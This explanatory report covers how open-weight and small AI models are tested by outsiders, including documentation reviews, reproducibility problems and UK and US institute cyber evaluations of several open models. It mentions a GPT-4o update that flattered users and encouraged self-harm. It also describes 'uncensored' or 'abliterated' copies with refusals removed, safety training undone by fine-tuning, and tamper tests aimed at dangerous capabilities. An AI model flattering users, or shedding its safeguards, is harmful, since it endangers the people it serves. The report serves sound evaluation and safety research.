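# Public evaluation and assurance of open-weight and smaller AI models

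## Which models exist, and what it means to evaluate or assure them

Public evaluation of AI models is testing by people outside the companies that build them, mainly government institutes, academic researchers and independent auditors. They measure what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its protections work. In assurance, an outsider also judges whether a developer's claims about its model are true. Most of this work covers a few very capable systems from a few large companies. Developers and hobbyists have posted millions of other models online for free download, and many of these are small or are altered copies of other models.

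### What publishing a model's weights changes

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. A comparatively short program then combines the weights with whatever the user types to produce an answer. Training is the expensive part. Once it is done, anyone with the files containing the weights and a big enough computer can run the model.

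The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the model's weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. An open-source model also comes with its code, an adequate account of its training data and a permissive licence (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, 2025). Many models that people call open lack the training code and the account of the data.

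Outsiders still gain a great deal from the weights alone. Miller and colleagues read 258 research papers that depended on having a model's weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the research into eight kinds of use. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except send prompts and read the replies. Five of the other seven uses, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, were possible only with the weights. The last two, examining a model's internals and fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples), mostly required the weights too. A downloaded copy also stays the same, whereas nobody can repeat outsiders' tests of a closed model after the company retires it.

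A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, lists what a company can do while it alone runs the model: watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, ban users, improve the safeguards when someone finds a hole, and take the model down. These are system-level safeguards, which are built around the model and aren't included in the released files. Model-level safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, are part of the weights, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. The developer can post a corrected version, but it can't change or remove the copies already on other people's machines.

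Licences do little to fill the gap. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the example of Meta, whose licence terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models. The Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

### Four groups of models

Closed frontier models get most of the attention. "Frontier" here means at or near the highest general capability at a given date, so the set of frontier models changes every few months. Anthropic's Claude Fable models are a current example.

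Anyone may download a large open-weight model, but running one takes a rack of specialised hardware or a rented equivalent. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek posted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October 2026. The *Models* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists it at 763 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up 763 gigabytes, far more than any home computer's graphics card can hold.

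Small models run on consumer hardware, which usually means they have up to a few tens of billions of parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, is near the top of that range. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it needs about 54 gigabytes of memory. Storing each parameter at lower precision, a technique called quantization, can reduce that to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Models like Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, with under two billion parameters, are at the other end of the range.

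Derivatives are models made from another model by fine-tuning it, merging it with others, compressing it, or training a new model on its outputs (distillation). They are defined by their origin, so they can be small or large. On 28 October 2026, four of the thirty models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, labels that uploaders use for copies modified to remove refusals. One of the four, built on Qwen3.8-27B, showed 1.73 million downloads. Another was a reworked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that appeared less than two weeks after the original.

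### How many there are, and which ones people download

That same page listed 3,192,960 models, up from 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. The total includes all public repositories, among them image generators, speech models, models that forecast numerical series, and duplicates in other file formats. Models that write text are a minority. Özcan and colleagues put their number at more than 200,000 in mid-2025.

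Counts of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family differ widely, probably in part because sources define a derivative differently. Hugging Face's spring review of its site (2026) found 113,000 by one method and over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Hugging Face's mid-year figure, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new derivatives appearing each day. By 1 December, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 was reporting more than 170,000 from Hugging Face's latest review, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives over 300,000.

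Very few of these repositories attract much use. In that spring review, the 200 most-downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. In the mid-year analysis, 85.6% had fewer than 200. The two analyses must have counted differently, because lifetime downloads never fall and the site had added only about half a million models since January, too few to explain the jump. By the later count, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 repositories, which is still a lot to test but far fewer than three million.

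Download counts, however, are a poor guide to testing priorities. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2 first in its snapshot of 9 July 2026, with 255.4 million downloads. It is an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare their meanings, and it can't generate text. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the mid-year report, thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. Models under one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion account for 1%.

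Downloads are also a rough measure of use. Automated software fetches the same small files repeatedly, and Hugging Face warns that this inflates their download counts. Among the ten most popular models in each size class, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters gets only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion. A cloud company may also download a large model once and serve it to many people.

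### Evaluation and assurance

An evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Suppose a company says its new model gives no useful help to someone breaking into computer networks. To evaluate the model, a tester gives it 100 intrusion exercises, with five attempts at each, and it completes four of the exercises.

The score doesn't settle the company's claim. The model may have refused exercises that it could have solved. A better prompt or a day of retraining might have raised the score to forty. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's full capability "elicitation", and it can matter as much as the choice of test. The exercises may also have been too unlike real networks, or the company may have released a later version than the one it lent out. However many evaluations are run, assurance also requires somebody other than the company to investigate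 these possibilities, weigh the score with the other evidence, and reach a justified judgement that the claim holds, or holds only for some users or uses.

### How deeply an outsider can look

How much testers can conclude depends heavily on what they can access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three established terms for access to the model itself.

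With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. The developer may also provide a version without safety training, or switch off the filters, which helps the tester distinguish refusal from inability. No one can try every possible input, so the result depends on how good the tester is at finding the right prompts.

Grey-box access gives the tester partial access to the model's internals. The tester might see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which gives a steadier estimate than repeated sampling, or might fine-tune the model on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper bound on capability.

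White-box access is full access to a model. Evaluators can see the intermediate values it computes (activations) and how its output would change if those values or the weights changed (gradients), and they can retrain it by any method. Some attacks that use this access have uncovered harmful behaviour that testing only inputs and outputs missed.

Charnock and colleagues then define three access levels (ALs), which combine access to the model with the information and time a tester also needs. They say that AL1 supports no more than basic assurance.

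| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | System prompt, topics excluded from training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds grey-box: fine-tuning, word probabilities, filter responses | Adds detailed testing methods and run-time settings | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
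| AL3 | Adds white-box: activations, gradients, any form of retraining | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the result |

The levels are a proposed interpretation of the "appropriate" access that companies should provide under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Practice at the time fell short of these levels. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no external evaluator had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

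Open-weight models don't fit neatly on this scale. Anyone can have white-box access to one, without permission and for as long as they like, but they may have almost no information about how it was trained and tested. Testers can't read the training data from the weights, so they may be unable to tell whether the model solved a problem or had already seen the answer, and they can't easily check which dangerous topics the developer filtered out. The files also don't include the developer's internal test results, which might contradict the testers' own. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can make up for the lack of another.

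A company that serves a closed model can see what people ask of it in its deployment logs. When thousands of people run an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody has such a record, including the developer. Unless the developer arranges earlier access, testers also get the weights on the same day as everyone else, when the weights can no longer be recalled if the testers find a problem.

### Compute thresholds

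Somebody has to decide which models deserve this attention, preferably before anyone has tested them. Several regulators have settled on a compute threshold, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The unit is the single arithmetic operation, and for a standard language model a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

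Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The appeal is mostly practical. A developer can work out the figure before training begins, but can't measure capabilities until there is a model to test. The figure is also hard to dispute, and a high enough threshold spares universities and small firms from duties meant for the largest companies. The figure also has some connection with risk. Özcan and colleagues say that size is no longer a perfect measure of a model's capabilities or risks but still serves as a proxy, since substantially larger models are often more capable. How well this holds for small models is an empirical question.

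Derivatives pose a separate difficulty, because a change that matters to a tester may add very little to the count of training operations. Fine-tuning the same 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, one part in 150,000 of the original training. Yet fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the person doing it means no harm.

### The coverage question

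Coverage is the share of a defined population of models that somebody has evaluated for a given risk. A coverage figure means very little unless it is clear which models public testing should cover, for which risks, how deeply, by whom and at whose expense.

Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of the open models that its editors think matter, lists 817. An institute that tested every one would cover all of that list but only 0.03% of the models on Hugging Face. Coverage of the list is probably the more useful measure, but a list of notable releases may well leave out the uncensored copy with 1.73 million downloads.

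Each risk needs a separate count, because a result for one doesn't carry over to another. AISI says that its tests of hacking ability don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The depth of an evaluation matters for the same reason that elicitation does. A model that refused to answer a list of harmful questions and a model that experts spent a month retraining and attacking have both been evaluated, but the results support very different conclusions.

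It is hardest to say who should do the testing, and who should pay for it, when a model is a derivative. A company with a closed frontier model can give testers access and cover their costs. The person who uploads an altered copy may be a hobbyist with no budget or testing experience, and the original developer has no control over what that person does. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Qwen itself published 54 of them. Somebody else would have to pay to test the other 28,477, or decide which are close enough to the original not to need testing.

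## Reviews of published documents: which models have been tested at all

The easiest way to estimate coverage is to read what developers have published about their tests. Most developers publish a document alongside a new model, such as a model card (a page of basic facts posted with the weights), a technical report, or a system card, which also describes the safeguards around the model. A reviewer picks a set of models, collects these documents, lists what a good evaluation should include, and marks each document against the list. This takes no special access and very little computing power, so a small team can review far more models than a testing institute can test. However, the reviewer can assess only what developers report, and a developer may have run tests it never published or briefly mentioned tests that were superficial.

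### One family in 37

In May 2026 RAND, an American research nonprofit, published the review most directly relevant to open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks that come with open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4, and compare them with current practice for 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. A family is usually a group of related models from one developer, such as one generation of Qwen in its various sizes. One family met all four, and most (at least 19) met none.

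Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why a test that suits a closed model can be inadequate for an open one. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers. Users can remove an open model's safeguards or teach it something harmful, and the developer can't recall the model if the test missed a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

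Casper and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to test open-weight models both as released and after tampering with them. Most technical reports for frontier open-weight models include no tests after tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one exception, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains how OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss towards dangerous capabilities before release. If the four RAND approaches include a test of this kind, gpt-oss is probably the one family that met them all. This is an inference, and another developer could have published similar tests by April 2026.

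Practice may also have changed since then. In November 2026, Z.AI, a large Chinese developer of open-weight models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It argues that a developer about to release weights should treat a lower level of dangerous capability as a warning sign than a closed-model developer would, because after release the developer cannot rely on filters or account bans. The framework sets out what developers should do, so it does not add to the number of models that have been tested.

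The RAND figure is poor even though its sample should be favourable. The 37 families it covers are a tiny part of the 200,000 or more text-generation models that Özcan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face. The original developers have the weights before anyone else and often have research staff, so there is little reason to expect better results from people who upload altered copies.

### What developers report at release

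*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2025) is the largest of these reviews. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties, meaning people other than the developer. The review scores coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, uneven performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention ("we check for bias"), 2 for a result with little about the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to make sense of it. Two annotators independently scored a subset of 390 items as a check.

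Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The developer average apparently includes reports that developers published after release, because the study's quarterly figures for the 186 release-time reports average only about 0.56, roughly halfway between no mention and a vague one. The third-party average is high partly because of how the papers were selected. Papers on privacy, for example, were included because a search for privacy found them, so they had little chance of scoring 0, while developers' technical reports were included whether or not they mentioned it. Developers do write very little about these subjects, but the comparison exaggerates how much better third parties do.

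Reporting has also become less detailed. The average score for environmental costs fell from above 2 in mid-2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The early quarters contain only four or five models each, but reporting also declined within companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. Few developers have ever reported on labour conditions, which appear in 15 of the 186 reports.

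Developers of open-weight models did not score consistently higher or lower than the others. In the sample of providers that Reuel and colleagues show, Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, while Anthropic averaged 0.51, Mistral 0.32 and Z.ai 0.29. The ten developers they interviewed talked more about incentives. One company developer said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another thought nonprofits evaluated less widely because they had less money.

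These 186 reports came from organisations that build foundation models. The study left out models fine-tuned for a particular use, so it doesn't cover most derivatives. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, studied documents closer to the ordinary Hugging Face page. They read 100 model cards and marked eleven kinds of information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% had some information on safety evaluation and about 60% had some on bias, but it was often superficial.

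Even 65% is surprisingly high, given how little most models on Hugging Face are used. The sample may explain this, since Mamirov and colleagues describe their hundred cards as diverse in type, size and use, not as a random sample of the whole site. The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

In a second exercise, the same researchers used software to search the web for documentation on 50 open and closed models, and had three language models vote on how complete it was. Safety subjects counted for more of the score than technical ones. Large developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while smaller providers scored between 40% and 65%. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available for tests for deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 for hallucination (stating false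 things as fact) and 116 of 200 for child safety.

A review of a single type of model can try to include every model of that type, which avoids some sampling problems. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) looked for all models that take spoken input and can follow open-ended instructions. They left out tools that do one job, such as transcription, and kept only the newest version in each family. This left 38 models, four of them proprietary. They then checked the model cards, reports and papers for any safety evaluation, treating fairness, toxicity and resistance to attack as part of safety.

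Eleven of the 38 models had documented safety tests. Documents for three more discussed safety without specifying the test languages. Only three models (8%) had documented tests in any language besides English. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal had the widest coverage, with tests in eight languages, but the test data was private.

Savoldi and colleagues also tested eight speech models with harmful and stereotyped requests in five languages. The models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, so an evaluation in English alone would have understated the rate in the other languages by about half. Phi-4-Multimodal was one of the two worst models tested, even though it had the best multilingual documentation of the 38, which is a good reason not to read a documentation score as a safety score.

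### Who tests when the developer doesn't

Third parties can fill some of these gaps. They can measure bias or harmful content with access to the model alone, but they can't find out what the developer paid its data labellers, or how much electricity the training used, unless the developer tells them. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties mostly evaluated American models, followed by Chinese ones, and attributed this mainly to popularity. Their sample was skewed the same way because they drew candidates from leaderboards and existing indexes, but they think less prominent models are neglected even after allowing for that.

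Third parties have reported many individual test scores. *Evaluation Cards*, a public database from the EvalEval Coalition (the research group behind the social-impact study), holds 134,652 distinct combinations of a model, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a scoring method, and third parties reported 92% of them. But most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an article about a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

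Both can be true because the database covers benchmarks of every kind, and running a public maths test on somebody else's model is much easier than running a serious safety evaluation. The total is also a poor guide to how many models have been tested. One collection in the database, aiXamine, contains 311 benchmarks, so running all of them on 100 models would produce 31,100 scores. A few hundred well-known models could account for most of the database, while millions of others have no entry.

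### Why nobody can rerun most published scores

In *Evaluation Cards*, 78% of the results lack at least one set-up detail that another tester would need. The most common omissions are the limit on output length, missing from 77% of results, and the decoding settings, missing from 76%.

Decoding is how software turns a model's calculations into text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software can always take the most likely token, which gives nearly the same answer each time, or pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. The output limit is the number of tokens after which the software stops the model, and it matters a lot for models that reason at length before they answer. If a model needs 20,000 tokens to work through a problem and the tester stops it at 4,000,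 it never reaches the answer and the tester marks it wrong.

Suppose a developer reports that its small model solves 60% of a set of 200 problems. An outsider downloads the same weights, runs the same problems and gets 45%. Random decoding could explain a little of this. It gives each score a standard error of at most

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

and gives the difference between two runs a standard error of at most about 5 points. A gap of 15 points is therefore very unlikely to be luck. The developer may have made a mistake, or picked the best of several runs, or changed the files after testing. Or it may have allowed longer answers. If it published its settings, the outsider could copy them and rule out that last explanation in an afternoon. Without them, the outsider can't show that the original score is wrong, and the developer can't easily show that it is right.

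Test results for an open-weight model depend on the software and settings used to run it as well as on the weights. This makes checking them harder than it ought to be when everybody has the same file. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam through several hosting companies. It ran the exam 32 times with each company, always with the model's reasoning effort set to "high", and the scores still differed surprisingly between hosts.

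The 78% is a strict count, since a single missing item is enough, and many of those omissions are probably harmless. *Evaluation Cards* had enough information to compare results from different set-ups in 2,761 cases, and the results diverged in 475 of those (17%). Results from different organisations diverged in 21% of comparisons. So most scores don't seem to diverge when the set-up or tester changes, but a reader who sees one score without its settings can't tell whether it belongs to the 17%.

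### What a gap in the documents proves

Reviewers can find only what has been published, and developers have reasons not to publish. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies therefore reported nothing rather than look bad. Such a company may well know how much electricity it used, even though a reviewer finds no figure. Reviews can also leave out published tests that fall outside their subject. Reuel and colleagues excluded the joint reports that developers publish with bodies such as AISI, because these cover matters like biological weapons rather than social impact. A model could therefore score 0 in all seven of their categories even after weeks of government testing.

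Readers who want to know whether a model was ever tested should be careful about assuming that a blank in the review means no test took place. For readers who want assurance, an unpublished test provides very little, because outsiders can't examine its method or compare its result with other evidence. This is particularly true of open-weight models, since the people relying on the test have often downloaded the file and have no contract with the developer. A regulator is better placed than either group because it can ask the developer for the missing results before paying to repeat the work.

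Reviews can also overstate coverage, mainly by counting brief mentions. Mamirov and colleagues found safety evaluation on about 65% of cards, but that figure includes cards that only touched on the subject. Longer documents have gaps too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The reports were among the most detailed in existence, and each included useful details that the others left out, but all three had room for improvement. Reuel and colleagues gave their top mark for a clear description of a test, regardless of the test's quality, on the reasonable grounds that nobody can judge a method that the developer hasn't described.

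All of these reviews except perhaps the speech survey over-represent well-known models, and even that survey kept only the latest version from each family. Well-known developers have more staff and more reason to protect their reputations, so the share of their models with a documented test is probably an upper limit for everyone else. This limit doesn't apply to unpublished tests, which could be common or rare.

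### Evaluation cards and what they would cost

Several groups want developers to report their results in a standard form. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on what is wrong with evaluation reports and presents a short card designed in response. The developer lists the kinds of input and output it tested, and the languages, which may be far fewer than the model supports. For each ability, it gives the benchmark, the score, how it calculated the score and how it prompted the model. Safety results go in a separate block with the same columns. Another block lists outside assessments, with each assessor's name and a link to the report.

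Dhar and colleagues tried the format on existing small models, using what the developers had already published. The card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct has nine capability results and one safety result, a score of 80.6, with no metric given, on a collection of safety tests. The card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base has eleven capability results, six of them without a metric, and a list of 63 languages. Its safety block is empty. Neither model has an outside assessment. A reader can see all this in a minute, but could easily read a long technical report without noticing that it has no safety results.

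Mamirov and colleagues would accept 20 to 30 essential fields, which developers would also publish in a machine-readable format so that a regulator could compare thousands of models automatically. The EvalEval database requires less of developers because it gathers existing scores and flags missing settings, but it is limited to what somebody has reported.

A small developer that has already run its tests should be able to fill in a card with little work. The decoding settings and output limit are normally in the test script, so the developer can copy them from there. Software could help with some of the rest. Dhar and colleagues suggest tools that draft the fields from existing documents for the developer to check. The automated scoring by Mamirov and colleagues cost less than six cents per model, which covered finding and reading documents but no testing.

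Filling in an empty safety block takes more resources. Dhar and colleagues say that a card should not force developers to run evaluations that need an unreasonable amount of computing power. That seems fair to a university group or a hobbyist, but it also means that the least-tested models can stay that way. Requiring the tests would create a different problem. Reuel and colleagues warn that heavier reporting duties could fall hardest on small developers and on organisations in the Global South, and one nonprofit developer told them that it lacked the researchers to do social-impact evaluations.

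The other lasting burden is responding to challenges to the card. Dhar and colleagues want each developer to provide a form for challenging the card's claims, identify the team that will respond, and publish deadlines for its decisions. If a challenge is right, the developer should correct the card or test again. A company can assign this work to somebody, but a person who uploaded a model two years ago and has since changed jobs probably won't do it, even though people may still be downloading the model.

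## Government tests of what leading open-weight models can do

Developers' documents contain only what developers chose to publish. A government institute can produce its own results, and it doesn't need the developer's agreement to test an open-weight model because it can download the weights. Two institutes have published detailed results of this kind: AISI in the UK and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 the US government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

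Both institutes have focused on how long the best open-weight models take to match the capabilities of the best closed ones. AISI treats this lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their own systems before similar abilities become available without system-level safeguards.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the testing in enough detail to follow from beginning to end.

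Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers, not through Z.ai's service or any other company's. They warn that tests through those services might give different results. Running the model privately was a reasonable precaution, given how much gpt-oss-120b's mathematics scores varied between hosting companies. It also keeps unpublished test questions away from the developer.

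CAISI tested a quantized version of the model with eight bits per parameter (FP8), rather than the unquantized version with 16 (FP16), because Z.ai itself seems to serve the FP8 version to its users. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommendations for the main settings, including temperature, output limit and maximum reasoning effort.

As a check, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition. The match makes a serious configuration mistake unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that FP8 does no harm. Both tests consist of short, separate questions, and GLM-5.2 gets more than 90% of GPQA-Diamond right. FP8's less precise parameters might matter little there but more in a programming task with hundreds of steps, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

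The harder benchmarks test the model as an agent, which means that it issues commands, reads what comes back and decides what to do next. An agent can continue for as long as somebody pays for it, so the budget affects the score. CAISI set the limit at one million weighted tokens for two of these benchmarks, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million for a third, SWE-Bench Verified. It calculated them as follows:

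weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Total input is usually by far the largest of the three, because the software resends the task's history to the model at every step. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens, read one million distinct tokens and received ten million counting repeats would use 830,000 of its budget of one million. On ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, CAISI instead limited each model to 300 messages per task.

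For comparison, CAISI ran the same benchmarks on closed models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It used versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that filters wouldn't hide what the models could do. The public can't get these versions, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have supplied them. CAISI therefore needed help from Z.ai's competitors to make a fair comparison, although it could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help.

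CAISI tested all the models with the safety training in their weights intact, so refusals could have lowered some of GLM-5.2's scores. They probably didn't lower its ExploitBench score, since it refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

### What GLM-5.2 scored

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Overall it was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and on cyber tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That makes the lag about six months overall and four months for cyber. These are some of the scores behind that judgement, as percentages with standard errors:

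| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | No score | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
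| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are two points apart, but the standard error of that difference is about seven points, so the test can't show which is better. Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 19 points with a standard error of about six, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The mathematics test is not useful for measuring a lag because every model answers nearly every question correctly.

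In PortBench, a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new versions work. CAISI wrote the benchmark and hasn't published it, so developers can't have trained on the tasks. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 came within four points of the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but was about 18 points behind it on PortBench.

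Z.ai may have trained its model on the public test or on something very like it. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, got almost the same scores on the two benchmarks (73% and 41%), so PortBench may just be harder in ways that separate models more.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the developer's choice of tests

CAISI had used much the same procedure in April 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek's own results showed the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

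Both sets of results could be correct. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, by one to five points. But it scored 46% against Opus 4.6's 63% on unpublished abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and 44% against 60% on PortBench. A developer could make the lag almost disappear by reporting mainly the tests on which its model did well, even if every score it reported was accurate. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them based on the results.

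CAISI combines the results of many tests into one score using item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% margin of just under 30 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has an estimated chance of about 93%.

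### AISI's measurements of the cyber lag

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways.

It first gave each model 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best closed models from four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

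AISI has 96 such tasks but used 70 to compare the results with older ones. When it ran the full set with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, which suggests that the lag doesn't depend on a tight token limit. The evidence is weakest for the hardest tasks, because there are only eight at expert level.

The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading cyber model even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks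 than narrow tasks. It also can't tell from the step count whether a model stalled because it lacked security skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

Overall, AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably narrowed, but the evidence is limited because the 2026 range comes from two models and the 2025 range comes from internal tests. Outsiders can't examine how AISI chose the models for those internal tests or matched them with closed ones.

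### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, early enough in principle for a worrying result to affect the decision to publish the weights.

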